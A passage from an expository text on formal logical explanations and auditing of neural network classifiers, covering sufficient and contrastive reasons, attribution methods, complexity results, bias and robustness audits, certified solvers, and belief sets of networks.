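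For input 110 and the order A, B, C, the first call tests whether we can free A. With B at 1 and C at 0, the neuron accepts whether A is 0 or 1, so A stays free. If we also free B, the neuron can receive 000, which it rejects, so we keep B. If we free C while B is fixed, the neuron can receive 011, which it also rejects, so we keep C. The result is {B = 1, C = 0}. The order C, B, A gives {A = 1, B = 1}.

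The algorithm makes one call per feature, which is 256 calls for an image of 16 by 16 pixels and 784 for an MNIST image. Testing each feature once is enough because the set of fixed features only shrinks. If freeing a feature could change the decision when it was tested, it can still do so at the end, when even fewer other features are fixed. So no kept feature can be removed, and the result is minimal.

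Freeing inputs one at a time may not give the smallest possible reason. Suppose a classifier computes "A or (B and C)" and the input is 111. If we start with A, we can free it because B and C are enough, but we then have to keep both. If we had started with B, we could have freed both B and C, leaving A alone as the reason.

We can use hitting sets to find a smallest sufficient reason. We choose a smallest set that shares an element with each contrastive reason found so far, and use the solver to check whether it guarantees the decision. If it doesn't, we use the solver's counterexample to find a new contrastive reason and try again. In the example, the contrastive reasons are {A, B} and {A, C}, and the smallest set that shares an element with both is {A}. The first set that passes the check is a smallest sufficient reason, but the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

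For a single neuron, we can find a smallest reason without a solver. On input 110, the example neuron's sum is 2.10, which exceeds the threshold by 1.58. Freeing A can lower the sum by at most 1.15, freeing B by 0.95 and freeing C by 1.05. We can free any one feature without risking a change in the decision, but no two, since even freeing B and C can lower the sum by 2.00. If we free features in order, starting with the one that can lower the sum least, and stop before the sum could fall below the threshold, the features that remain form a smallest reason.

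### Three white pixels

Shi and colleagues used the SDD of the network that told handwritten 0s from 1s to compute sufficient reasons for its decisions. They took one correctly classified test image of each digit. The shortest reason for the 0 was three white pixels out of 256. The shortest reason for the 1 was three patches of black pixels to the left and right and two white pixels in the centre.

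Once the three white pixels are in place, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the values of the other 253 pixels. To demonstrate this, the researchers filled in the other pixels so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They also turned a 1 into an image that looked like a 0 but that the network classified as a 1, and they found similar results for other pairs of digits.

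One can read this as a real flaw in the network. Three pixels do not make a figure a 0, yet they determine the network's answer for one in eight of all possible images. The network's high test accuracy did not reveal this. Shi and colleagues concluded that the network had learned only which pixels best separate the training images, not the conceptual difference between the digits.

One can also object that the guarantee covers about 10^76 images, nearly all of which look like random noise and will never occur. The network's high accuracy supports this objection. Because the network labels every image with these three white pixels as a 0 and is rarely wrong on the test set, hardly any 1 in that set can contain all three. The pixels may therefore be good evidence for a 0 among real digits.

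Both readings are correct, but the objection weakens this reason less than it seems to. If we ignored the impossible images, the three pixels would still be sufficient, and perhaps two would be enough. Including impossible inputs can only make sufficient reasons longer than necessary. Such inputs are a more serious problem for contrastive reasons, which may describe a change that nobody could make. Whether the fooling image matters depends on how people use the network. If anyone can submit an edited image, the fooling image may well occur.

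### Limiting which inputs count

One reply is to state which inputs are possible and consider only those. Gorji and Rubin studied sufficient reasons under such domain constraints in 2022. Suppose every loan applicant with a house also has a steady income. Inputs 010 and 011 then never occur. For input 111, the house alone is now a sufficient reason, because the only possible inputs with a house are 110 and 111, and the neuron accepts both. The house is also the only contrastive reason, since an applicant who lost the income but kept the house is impossible.

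The solver can add the constraint to its list, but somebody has to write the constraint and make sure it is true. That is easy for houses and incomes, but nobody has a formula for "looks like a handwritten digit". The shorter reason also omits the income, even though "house" is sufficient only because of the income that comes with it. If one of two linked features is protected, such as ethnicity, a reason may include the other one instead.

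Another reply is to accept a high probability instead of a guarantee. A probabilistic sufficient reason fixes some features, draws the rest from a distribution and requires that the decision stay the same with at least a chosen probability. Anchors, a method from 2018, looks for such reasons by sampling. For input 111, if we draw the free features by tossing fair coins, the probabilities are as follows:

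| Fixed values | Probability that the neuron accepts |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| A = 1 | 75% |
| B = 1 | 75% |
| C = 1 | 25% |
| A = 1, C = 1 | 50% |
| B = 1, C = 1 | 50% |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 100% |

If a probability of 75% is enough, A alone is a reason, which is shorter than "A and B". But fixing more can lower the probability. In the table, adding C to A reduces it from 75% to 50%. The deletion algorithm relies on this never happening. With a required probability of 50% and the order A, B, C, it frees A, keeps B because C alone gives only 25%, and then frees C. It returns {B}, which is not minimal because the empty set already gives 50%.

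*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which minimal exact reasons are easy to find. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing more features never lowers the probability averaged over all inputs, although it can lower the probability for a single input. In the example, fixing C lowers the probability for input 111 from 50% to 25%, but raises the average over all eight inputs from 50% to 62.5%. The deletion approach therefore works again if we ask which features determine the classifier's decisions in general. However, the answer is of little use to an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused one particular loan.

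It is also hard to choose the distribution. If we set the pixels of a digit by coin toss, we mostly get noise again. If we draw images from a dataset instead, fixing a few dozen pixels may leave only one matching image, the one we want to explain. The probability is then 100%, but we learn nothing from it.

### Formal explanations for larger networks

Decisions of ordinary ReLU networks with real-valued inputs can also have sufficient reasons, with the free features ranging over intervals rather than over 0 and 1. Solvers usually handle each ReLU with a yes/no variable that records whether its output is zero, and each variable can double the size of the search. Three papers from 2026 address this problem in different ways.

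Gomes and colleagues try a quick estimate before calling the solver. Working from the inputs to the outputs, they compute an interval that is sure to contain each neuron's value. In their example, a network receives 0.7 and 0.2, and its two class scores are 1.4 and 0.4. If the second input is free to vary between 0.2 and 0.5, the first score lies between 1.1 and 1.7 and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. The first score is always higher, so the second input can stay free without a solver call. If the first input varies between 0 and 0.7 instead, the intervals overlap, and the solver is needed to check whether that input can stay free. The intervals still simplify the solver's task, because they show that some ReLUs are always active or always zero, and these no longer need yes/no variables.

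On images with 64 features and a network of six layers with 12 neurons each, this cut the total time for 180 explanations from 3,505 to 376 seconds. On MNIST, with six layers of eight neurons, 20 explanations took 2,513 seconds instead of 9,171. For some smaller networks, the estimates took more time than they saved. With four layers of eight neurons, the MNIST explanations took 2,444 seconds instead of 1,456.

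Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, cut the range of a feature in half and check each half separately. The decision is guaranteed over the whole range exactly when it is guaranteed in both halves, and the network is often simpler within a half. Cutting three features produces eight parts. On networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, three cuts reduced the total time from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds for a heart disease dataset, but increased it from 463 to 626 seconds for a hepatitis dataset. With two hidden layers, cutting features never helped. The researchers chose the features to cut at random, so a better choice might bring larger gains.

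Both methods find exactly the same reasons as the original algorithm. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles a much larger network by giving up part of the guarantee. It allows each free pixel to change only slightly, and it replaces the solver with linear bounds on how much the free pixels could help each rival class.

As with the single neuron, we use the bounds to limit the total effect of the pixels we free. The predicted class has a certain lead over each rival, and every pixel we free can reduce that lead. In the paper's worked example, the leads over two rivals are 10 and 20. Freeing the three features could reduce the first lead by 2, 7 and 3, and the second by 8, 4 and 3. The method frees the third feature first because it takes at most 30% of either lead, while the first could take 40% and the second 70%. It can then free the first feature too, but not the second,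 because the total reduction in the first lead could reach 12. Checking each feature separately would be unsafe. For input 110, for example, we can free any one feature but no two.

After freeing some pixels, the method limits how many more can vary at once, recomputes the bounds and looks for further pixels to free. The method was tested on a residual network (one with connections that skip layers) with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10. A single round freed about 5 of 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful GPU. The researchers report 241 freed pixels for the full pipeline over the whole dataset. The explanations therefore still contained between about half and three quarters of the image, which makes them hard to read as reasons. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network.

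FAME compares more favourably on smaller networks. For a convolutional network on MNIST, its explanations averaged 122 pixels and took 5.6 seconds, against 160 pixels and 56.7 seconds for VERIX+, a leading exact method. FAME, though approximate, can find shorter explanations because VERIX+ guarantees only that its explanations are minimal, and a minimal explanation can be larger than one found by another method. For a fully connected network on traffic signs, FAME's explanations were longer, at 333 features against 313, but took 5 seconds instead of 56.

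| Method | Largest case described here | Time | What it relaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval estimates (Gomes and colleagues) | 784 inputs, six layers of 8 neurons | 2,513 seconds for 20 images | nothing |
| Slicing (Queiroz and colleagues) | 13 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 neurons | 1,974 seconds for a set of test cases | nothing |
| FAME (Boumazouza and colleagues) | 1,024 pixels, seven-layer residual network | about 32 minutes per image | only small changes count, and some pixels may be unnecessary |

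The limit on changes also answers the objection about impossible inputs, because every image it allows looks almost the same as the original. For the same reason, FAME could not have found the 1 that the digit network classifies as a 0.

### Scores instead of reasons

Feature attribution, the more common approach in practice, gives every feature a score. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, uses Shapley values from cooperative game theory. To compute them, we fix the features one after another, note how much each step changes the expected output, and average over all possible orders.

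For input 111, the probabilities in the earlier table are also the expected outputs, and the averages are 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and −1/6 for C. C's negative score is useful because it shows that the default counted against the applicant. But we can't tell from the scores that A and B together are enough to determine the output. For input 110, all three features score 1/6, and we can't tell from this that any two are enough. C also receives a score for 111 although it belongs to no sufficient reason. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) make a similar point in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*. They translated networks whose neurons fire in discrete time steps into Boolean formulas and used solvers to find sufficient reasons for MNIST digits. Unlike SHAP, their method guarantees that an explanation contains no completely irrelevant pixels.

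Attribution methods are hard to test because we rarely know the correct scores. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, avoided this problem by training networks on known formulas. They generated random formulas with 3 to 10 variables and trained ReLU networks with 12 inputs until the networks made no errors on the truth table. They compared each method's scores with each variable's degree of responsibility for the output.

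A variable's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the output depends on that variable. For yes/no features, it equals 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive reason that contains the feature, or 0 if there is none. For input 111, A and B have responsibility 1 and C has 0. For 110, all three have 1/2.

The table shows the average distance from the correct scores for formulas with ten variables, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

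| Method | Only "and" and "or" | Also "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input times gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

The researchers built B-ReX, the tool that did best, to approximate responsibility. Shapley values measure something else, and the two measures differ for C on input 111, so a tool that computed Shapley values perfectly could still do badly in this comparison. The results are better evidence that the methods measure different things than that some of them are wrong.

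Another test is less open to this criticism. It measured how often a method's top-scoring features were exactly the relevant ones, using an earlier study's definition of relevance. For a network that had perfectly learned the formula "(x1 exclusive-or x2) and (x3 exclusive-or x4)", saliency did best, succeeding on 77% of inputs, compared with 73% for DeepLift, 64% for B-ReX and 54% for Shapley values.

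### Which explanations are easy to compute

Whether an explanation is feasible to compute depends on both the model and the question. Bassan and colleagues summarize earlier results and add results on averages over inputs. In the table, "fast" means the running time grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal sufficient reason | fast | hard; one solver call per feature |
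| A smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | harder still |
| A smallest contrastive reason | fast | NP-hard |
| A minimal probabilistic reason for one decision | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A minimal probabilistic reason on average over inputs | fast if features are independent | fast for a fixed dataset |
| Exact SHAP values | fast | NP-hard |

"Harder still" means that the task would probably remain difficult even if a solver answered every call instantly. We would have to search through many candidate sets and, for each one, check that no setting of the free features changes the decision. Finding a smallest contrastive reason requires only one set of changes that works, and we can check it with a single run of the network.

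Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can even approximate the smallest probabilistic reason for one decision of a neural network with a guarantee of coming within any fixed factor of its size. This holds even if the dataset contains a single point.

The last row comes from *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, which also gives fast attribution algorithms for linear models and tree ensembles. Fast attribution doesn't guarantee fast logical explanations, since sufficient reasons are hard to compute for tree ensembles such as random forests.

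If a network is small enough to compile into an OBDD, Shi and colleagues can compute the size of a smallest contrastive reason in time proportional to the diagram's size. At each node, they compare how many changes are needed to flip the decision if they keep the input's own value and if they change it, counting that change as one. For a network that distinguished 1s from 2s, they found a test image of each digit with a contrastive reason of a single pixel.

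## Auditing the whole classifier

A refused applicant needs an explanation of one decision, but a regulator has to judge every decision a classifier could make, and tests cover only a few of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts heuristic searches for counterexamples with verification. A heuristic search can prove a fault by finding a counterexample, but it can't prove that no faults exist. Verification can, but it takes much more computation. A network's Boolean function makes verification possible because it specifies the output for every input.

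### What an auditor can ask

Audemard and colleagues formally define several questions about a complete classifier, including the first four in the table. The last column gives the answers for the example neuron.

| Question | What to check | Example neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Does a feature matter at all? | Does flipping it ever change the output? | All three do. C, for instance, separates 100 from 101. |
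| Does it push one way only? | Does switching it from 0 to 1 ever cause both acceptances and rejections? | A and B push only towards acceptance, C only towards rejection. |
| Is any value mandatory for acceptance? | Do all accepted inputs share it? | No |
| How many inputs are in a class? | Count the accepted inputs. | 4 of 8 |
| How many inputs violate a rule, such as "no loans after a default"? | Count the accepted inputs with C = 1. | One, 111 |
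| Are two models equivalent? | Is there an input on which they differ? | It is equivalent to the neuron A + B − C ≥ 1. |

A feature is monotone if it can push the classifier's decision in only one direction. Audemard and colleagues use a loan example to show why this matters. If an applicant without a high income gets a loan, the classifier should not refuse the same applicant after their income rises. They also suggest counting the inputs that the classifier assigns to each class, since a class that is much larger or smaller than expected may point to a problem with the training data.

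Several of these questions can be answered by comparing two functions. A program that checks equivalence can find unused features by testing whether fixing a feature at 0 and at 1 gives equivalent functions. The example neuron computes "A or B" when C = 0 and "A and B" when C = 1. These aren't equivalent, so the neuron uses C. Every input that satisfies "A and B" also satisfies "A or B", so changing C from 0 to 1 can only change the decision from acceptance to rejection.

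Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves similar connections for ReLU networks with real-valued inputs. Checking that a private part of the input never affects the output is exactly as hard as checking that two networks are equivalent. Both problems are coNP-complete, as is checking monotonicity. Anyone can therefore quickly confirm a violation once it is found, but there is probably no method that can always quickly prove that none exists.

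It can be even harder to tell whether a feature plays a role in one particular decision. For input 111, the only sufficient reason is "A and B", so C is redundant for this decision although it matters for others. To show that C is redundant here, we have to rule out every sufficient reason that contains it, whereas a single pair of inputs, such as 100 and 101, is enough to show that C matters somewhere. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that finding redundant features is harder for single decisions than for the whole classifier, for both neural networks and decision trees. They also prove that a classifier has only one minimal set of features whose values determine all its decisions, while a single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons.

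Backdoors are harder to rule out than the faults in the table. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a network give an attacker's chosen output whatever the rest of the input contains. The three white pixels that always make the digit network answer "0" act as a trigger, though nobody planted them. An auditor has to search through possible triggers and check all the inputs that could contain each one. Wurm proves that when the trigger's values come from a fixed list, this problem is one level harder than checking robustness. A manageable number of robustness checks therefore cannot replace the search, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is wrong.

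The Boolean function is not enough to answer some questions about a network. For example, whether a memory fault could make the network unsafe depends on its weights, which the function does not determine. Wurm shows that questions of this kind are hard even for networks whose neurons only add up weighted inputs, although the usual verification questions are easy for such networks.

### Unused and monotone pixels

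Shi and colleagues checked every input pixel of their network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found that most were monotone. This suggests that the network's overall behaviour was fairly simple. Such checks are hard in general, even for a single neuron, but take only polynomial time on an SDD.

Many pixels along the right and bottom edges were unused because no filter read them. Another unused block lay closer to the middle of the image. Its pixels fed into only one second-layer filter, and the final neuron's decision never depended on that filter's output. This is hard to see from the wiring because the pixels are connected to the output.

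The researchers also computed how often each pixel is white across all images the network classifies as a 1. Pixels in the middle were white somewhat more often than others. These images include half-random patterns as well as digits, so the frequencies describe the network's rule rather than the typical appearance of a handwritten 1.

### How many flips change a decision

The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of features that we must flip to change it, which is the size of its smallest contrastive reason. For the example neuron, it depends on how many of A, B and not-C are true. If one or two of them are true, one flip is enough. This is the case for six of the eight inputs. The exceptions are 110, where all three are true, and 001, where none is, and these need two flips. The mean robustness is therefore

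(6 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 8 = 1.25.

Shi and colleagues compute this mean without going through the inputs one by one. They start with the set of accepted inputs and remove every input that a single flip would take out of the set. For the example neuron, this removes 100, 010 and 111, so these have robustness 1. The next round removes the remaining input, 110, so its robustness is 2. The same procedure works for the rejected inputs.

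The method represents each set of inputs as a circuit. To remove the inputs, it sets a variable to 0 and to 1, requires the circuit to be true in both cases, and repeats this for every variable. For the example neuron, setting A to 1 gives "B or not-C" and setting it to 0 gives "B and not-C". Both are true only when B is 1 and C is 0, so the condition for A is "B and not-C". The same step gives "A and not-C" for B and "A and B" for C. Together, the three conditions leave only "A and B and not-C", which is input 110. The method then counts how many inputs each round removes. The SDDs can grow exponentially over many rounds, as they can during compilation.

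### Why the average is harder than a single case

A single input that differs from the original in fewer than k features and has the other output is enough to show that a decision's robustness is less than k. A SAT solver can search for such an input, and repeating the search with different values of k gives the exact robustness. Proving that no such input exists is harder, and Shi and colleagues show that deciding whether robustness is at least k is coNP-complete.

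The proof starts from a standard coNP-complete problem, deciding whether a formula g is always true. We add a new variable Y and form "g or Y", which cannot be always false because it is true whenever Y is. So if no number of flips can change its output, g must be always true. A fast method for computing robustness would therefore also give a fast way to decide whether g is always true.

The average depends on how many inputs have each level of robustness, so finding one input is not enough. This time, we form "g and Y". Every input that satisfies this formula has robustness 1, because switching Y to 0 makes the formula false. The sum of their robustness is therefore the number of inputs that satisfy g, which is 3 if g is "A or B".

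Computing the average is therefore at least as hard as counting solutions, or PP-hard. PP is a class of problems that includes deciding whether most inputs satisfy a formula. Shi and colleagues prove PP-hardness for the average over accepted inputs. A compiled circuit helps with such questions.

### Two networks with similar accuracy

Shi and colleagues also compared the robustness of their two networks for telling 1s from 2s, which differed only in their random seeds.

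| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Mean robustness over all 2^256 images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Mean robustness over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |

The networks differ by only 1.25 percentage points in accuracy, but changing a decision of network 1 takes more than three times as many flips as changing one of the other network, averaged over all images. On the test images, the ratio is only about 1.7. Both networks are less robust on real digits than on images in general, so the average over all images overstates their robustness in use.

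An auditor should usually prefer an average over inputs that the classifier is likely to meet. Almost all of the 2^256 possible images are noise, and it matters little how many pixels we must flip to change the network's output on them. For the example neuron, if 80% of applicants have an income, a house and no default, and nobody is a 001, the mean rises from 1.25 to 1.8. The average over likely inputs is also easier to compute, because it takes one robustness calculation per test image and no counting.

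The average over all images is still useful because it is exact, doesn't depend on the choice of test images, and can show differences between networks when there is little data. Here, network 1 does better on both averages.

Neither average shows the weakest cases. The test images with single-pixel contrastive reasons came from network 2, so an auditor should also check how many realistic inputs are this fragile. The researchers suggest that fragile images can point to unusual or faulty examples in the data. Robustness is calculated for the most effective choice of pixels to flip, so it measures resistance to deliberate attack better than resistance to random noise, which would rarely hit exactly those pixels.

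### Bias as dependence on protected features

A protected feature is one that a decision should not depend on, such as gender, ethnicity or zip code. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if changing only protected features can change the decision. A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision.

Suppose the default in the loan example happened so long ago that lenders are no longer allowed to consider it, which makes C a protected feature. The table compares applicants who differ only in C.

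| Income and house (AB) | No default (C = 0) | Default (C = 1) | Biased decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | reject | reject | no |
| 01 | accept | reject | yes |
| 10 | accept | reject | yes |
| 11 | accept | accept | no |

Four of the eight decisions are biased. For example, the decision on 100 is biased because the neuron accepts 100 but rejects 101. The decision on 110 is unbiased because the neuron accepts both 110 and 111.

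Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If a reason contains none, it still guarantees the decision when the protected features change. Conversely, if no change to the protected features can alter the decision, the other features guarantee it by themselves, so some minimal set of them is a sufficient reason. The decision on input 100 is biased because its only sufficient reason, "A and not-C", contains the protected feature C. Input 110 has three sufficient reasons, and its decision is unbiased because one of them is "A and B".

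The other two reasons for 110, "A and not-C" and "B and not-C", do mention C. This proves that the classifier is biased, even though this decision is not. "A and not-C" is minimal, so A alone does not guarantee acceptance. The neuron must therefore reject some input with A = 1 and C = 1 that it would accept if C were 0. Here it rejects 101 but accepts 100, so its decision on 101 is biased.

With several protected features, testing them one at a time can miss bias. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected. Bob is a man from a rich hometown who has good grades but failed the exam. Changing only his gender or only his hometown makes no difference, but changing both leads to rejection. His two sufficient reasons are "good grades and male" and "good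 grades and rich hometown". Each contains a protected feature, so under the theorem, the decision is biased.

The complete reason for a decision combines all the reasons in one formula, so an auditor doesn't need to list them. The decision is unbiased exactly when replacing all the unprotected literals in this formula with "true" makes it always true. For 100, the complete reason "A and not-C" becomes "not-C", which can be false, so the decision is biased. For 110, "A and B" becomes true and makes the whole formula true, so the decision is unbiased.

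### Proxies and other gaps in the definition

The definition detects only direct dependence on a protected feature, so a classifier can easily satisfy it by leaving that feature out. Suppose ethnicity is protected but is not an input to the example neuron. Then no decision counts as biased with respect to ethnicity, even if house ownership acts as a proxy for it. Among applicants with an income and a default, the neuron approves exactly those who own a house. If 80% of these applicants in one ethnic group and 20% in another own houses, the neuron approves the two groups at those same rates.

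We could also declare house ownership protected, as Darwiche and Hirth's inclusion of zip code suggests. However, almost any useful feature is related to ethnicity, gender or age to some degree, so somebody has to decide which links are acceptable. We can't decide this from the formula. We can't even tell from it that house ownership is a proxy, because that depends on how features occur together among real applicants.

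The definition also does not account for how often bias occurs or whether the classifier makes more mistakes for one group than another. It can be too strict as well, because a classifier counts as biased even if the only inputs that reveal the bias could never occur. A proof that a classifier is unbiased in this sense therefore rules out one form of discrimination completely, but does not rule out others.

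To find proxies, an auditor needs records of decisions together with the applicants' protected characteristics. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) discusses tools that monitor a classifier while it is in use. Such a tool can compare groups using only a few stored statistics, such as the number of applications and approvals in each group. But the tool has to keep all past decisions to check that the classifier treats similar individuals alike, because any past applicant may be similar to the next one.

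### Answers with proofs

If a solver reports a violation, it supplies an input that we can run through the network to confirm the result. If it reports that no violation exists, we have to trust the solver or check a proof. According to Yang and colleagues, tools in the annual competitions for neural network verification have repeatedly given wrong answers. Their solver for BNNs, which stores each neuron as a single constraint, produces a proof in small steps that a separate program checks. They proved this checker correct down to its machine code, so an auditor does not have to trust the much more complicated solver.

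They tested the tools on 960 questions about the robustness of BNNs. The inputs sought exist for 835 of these questions, but not for the 125 described earlier. Yang and colleagues argue that trained networks can be expected to have such inputs and that counting them is often more informative than asking whether any exist. They therefore also built a certified counter and ran it on all 960 questions. The table shows how many answers each approach produced and how many of those also passed the check within the time limits.

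| | Native BNN constraints | Clauses | Linear inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions answered (of 125) | 125 | 77 | 123 |
| Yes/no answers certified | 124 | 77 | 67 |
| Counts produced (of 960) | 832 | 663 | 816, without certificates |
| Counts certified | 827 | 41 | not tested |

Little more than half of the proofs based on linear inequalities passed in time. Clauses did worst at certified counting because they introduce a huge number of extra variables, and the certificate must record a value for each.

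The counts are estimates. The counter adds random conditions, each of which rules out about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. If 37 solutions remain after 20 conditions, the estimate is 37 × 2^20, or about 39 million. With the settings in these tests, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. The certificate shows that the counter listed the remaining solutions correctly, but it doesn't remove this uncertainty. The estimates are precise enough to distinguish a thousand violations from a million, but not to prove that one network has slightly fewer violations than another.

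Yang and colleagues also found a bug in the solver when they ran test problems through the certification tools. When a neuron's output is false, the solver negates each input literal so that it can use the same rule as for true outputs. But it didn't update its records of which literals to watch, so its counts of true and undecided literals could be wrong and lead to false deductions. They say that ordinary testing would have struggled to detect the bug, which could have caused the solver to declare a network safe by mistake.

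A certificate covers only the question the solver received. The auditor still has to check that the constraints describe the right network and that the rule matches what the regulator intended.

### Auditing from explanations alone

Companies may refuse to share their networks and instead offer an explanation with each decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether an outsider could detect made-up explanations. In their model, the auditor receives a random sample of inputs with their decisions and explanations, but cannot choose the inputs. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the classifier there. A sufficient reason has this form. Its region contains all inputs that share the listed values, and its rule assigns them all the same decision.

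To test an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs from the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of inputs in the smallest region. Their theorem requires at least one feature to vary continuously, but the same difficulty arises with yes/no features. The reason "A and B" covers a quarter of all inputs, so an auditor would soon see other inputs it covers. If features were independent coin tosses, a reason that fixes 30 of them would cover about one input in a billion.

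Explanations of complex classifiers often cover tiny regions. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the classifier separates the middle one from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that applies a linear rule within a ball either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most a 3^(1−d) share of all the data, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 21, that limit is about one in 3.5 billion.

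The result does not rule out all audits of this kind. The researchers also describe a method that works if the regions are reasonably large, and they expect that some explanations of simple tabular data can be audited. Their model excludes SHAP because SHAP scores have no clear region or rule. Even an explanation that matches the classifier perfectly can mislead, for instance by emphasizing a harmless reason when several exist.

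Explanations can help an auditor a great deal if they are reliable. *XAudit* (2022) studies how many queries it takes to tell whether a classifier is sensitive to a feature. For linear classifiers, one query is enough if the answer includes a counterfactual explanation, which is a nearby input with the opposite decision. With real-valued features, the shortest change that flips a linear classifier's decision is along its weight vector, so features with zero weight stay the same. Anchors help less in the worst case but help considerably on average. The contrast with Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's result comes largely from whether the auditor can trust the explanations, since a false counterfactual could hide the feature the auditor is looking for.

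### What access an auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an independent auditor needs more access to the model, such as access to its parameters or training data. The right kind of access depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

| Access | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations for a sample of inputs | whether broad explanations match the decisions |
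| Answers to queries of the auditor's choice | individual violations, but not the absence of rare ones |
| The network's weights, or an exact circuit | proofs, counts and equivalence, if the network is small enough |
| Records of real applicants, including protected characteristics | differences between groups, and proxies |

Access to the network's weights makes an explanation much easier to check. A solver can test in one call whether "A and B" is sufficient, however rare the counterexamples are. The company could give an auditor this access in confidence, without publishing the network.

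To audit a lender fully, we would want both the weights and the applicants' records, because neither can replace the other. The auditor also needs evidence that the lender uses the network being examined, and has to repeat the check after every update. Comparing the old and new networks exactly can reduce the work of rechecking. For example, the earlier update that lowers the example neuron's threshold to 0.07 changes only the decision on 101, from rejection to acceptance. The default then no longer affects applicants who have an income but no house, and the number of biased decisions falls from four to two.

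## What a classifier believes, and the rules for changing beliefs

When the example neuron's threshold falls to 0.07, it starts to accept input 101, so the statement "this person has a house or a clean record" is no longer true of every approved applicant. Logicians have studied such changes since the 1980s, mostly for people and databases. Their theory of belief change describes how a set of statements should change when one must be added or removed. To apply the theory to a network, we first have to decide what counts as a belief of the network.

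### The belief set of a network

Aravanis represents a binary network by the set of all sentences true in every world the network accepts. The example neuron accepts 100, 010, 110 and 111, so its belief set contains "A or B", "A or not-C" and "B or not-C", along with everything that follows from them, such as "if C, then A and B". It contains neither A nor not-A, because the neuron accepts some inputs with an income and one without. B and C are undecided in the same way.

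Three variables allow 256 sentences with different meanings, one for each set of worlds. Sixteen of them are true in all four accepted worlds and belong to the belief set. Another 16 are false in all four, so the belief set contains their negations. The remaining 224 are undecided. Each time the classifier accepts one world fewer, the number of beliefs doubles. When only one accepted world is left, the belief set contains every sentence or its negation.

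### Constant networks and swapped labels

If a network accepts every input, the definition gives it a belief set containing only tautologies, such as "A or not-A". This seems reasonable, since we learn nothing about an input from the fact that such a network accepts it. Aravanis's network for "at least two of three inputs" accepted every input at the start of its training.

If a network rejects every input, no sentence is false in any accepted world, so every sentence belongs to the belief set. The set then contains both A and not-A, which makes it inconsistent. This is odd, because refusing every loan is no more contradictory than approving every loan.

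Suppose the lender swaps the labels, so that an output of 1 means refusal. The program treats every applicant as before, but the inputs with output 1 are now 000, 001, 011 and 101. The belief set contains "not-A or not-B", "not-A or C" and "not-B or C". No world satisfies both this belief set and the original one, so the same program has two contradictory belief sets. The belief set of the program that refuses everyone now contains only tautologies, and that of the program that approves everyone is inconsistent. A network with one output for approval and another for refusal can have both belief sets at once, because Aravanis's method treats each output as a separate network.

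### What is left of the word "belief"

"The network believes A or B" can only mean that every applicant the loan classifier approves has an income or a house. A person's beliefs are different because they are about how things are. If a detective believes that the butler or the gardener did it, the worlds that fit this belief are candidates for the actual world. The four inputs that the classifier accepts are not candidates in this sense, because applicants of all four kinds may apply on the same day, and the classifier receives a complete description of each.

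On this reading, the contradiction disappears. Everyone the program approves satisfies "A or B", and everyone it refuses satisfies "not-A or not-B". Swapping the labels only changes which group the belief set describes. But we then have to say which group of inputs a belief set describes.

The ordinary theory of belief change also uses the word "belief" loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that a belief set is an idealization because it contains every logical consequence of what someone believes, and nobody can think of them all. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore regarded a belief set as a set of commitments. This suits networks fairly well, since a network can be committed to "A or B" through its decisions even if nothing in its weights corresponds to that sentence. However, a network, unlike a person, cannot fail to live up to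 its commitments, because we read its belief set off its decisions.

A classifier's beliefs here are only a set of sentences, closed under logical consequence, that can gain or lose members. This is enough for the mathematics of belief change, which requires only sets of worlds and a ranking of them.

### Expansion, revision and contraction

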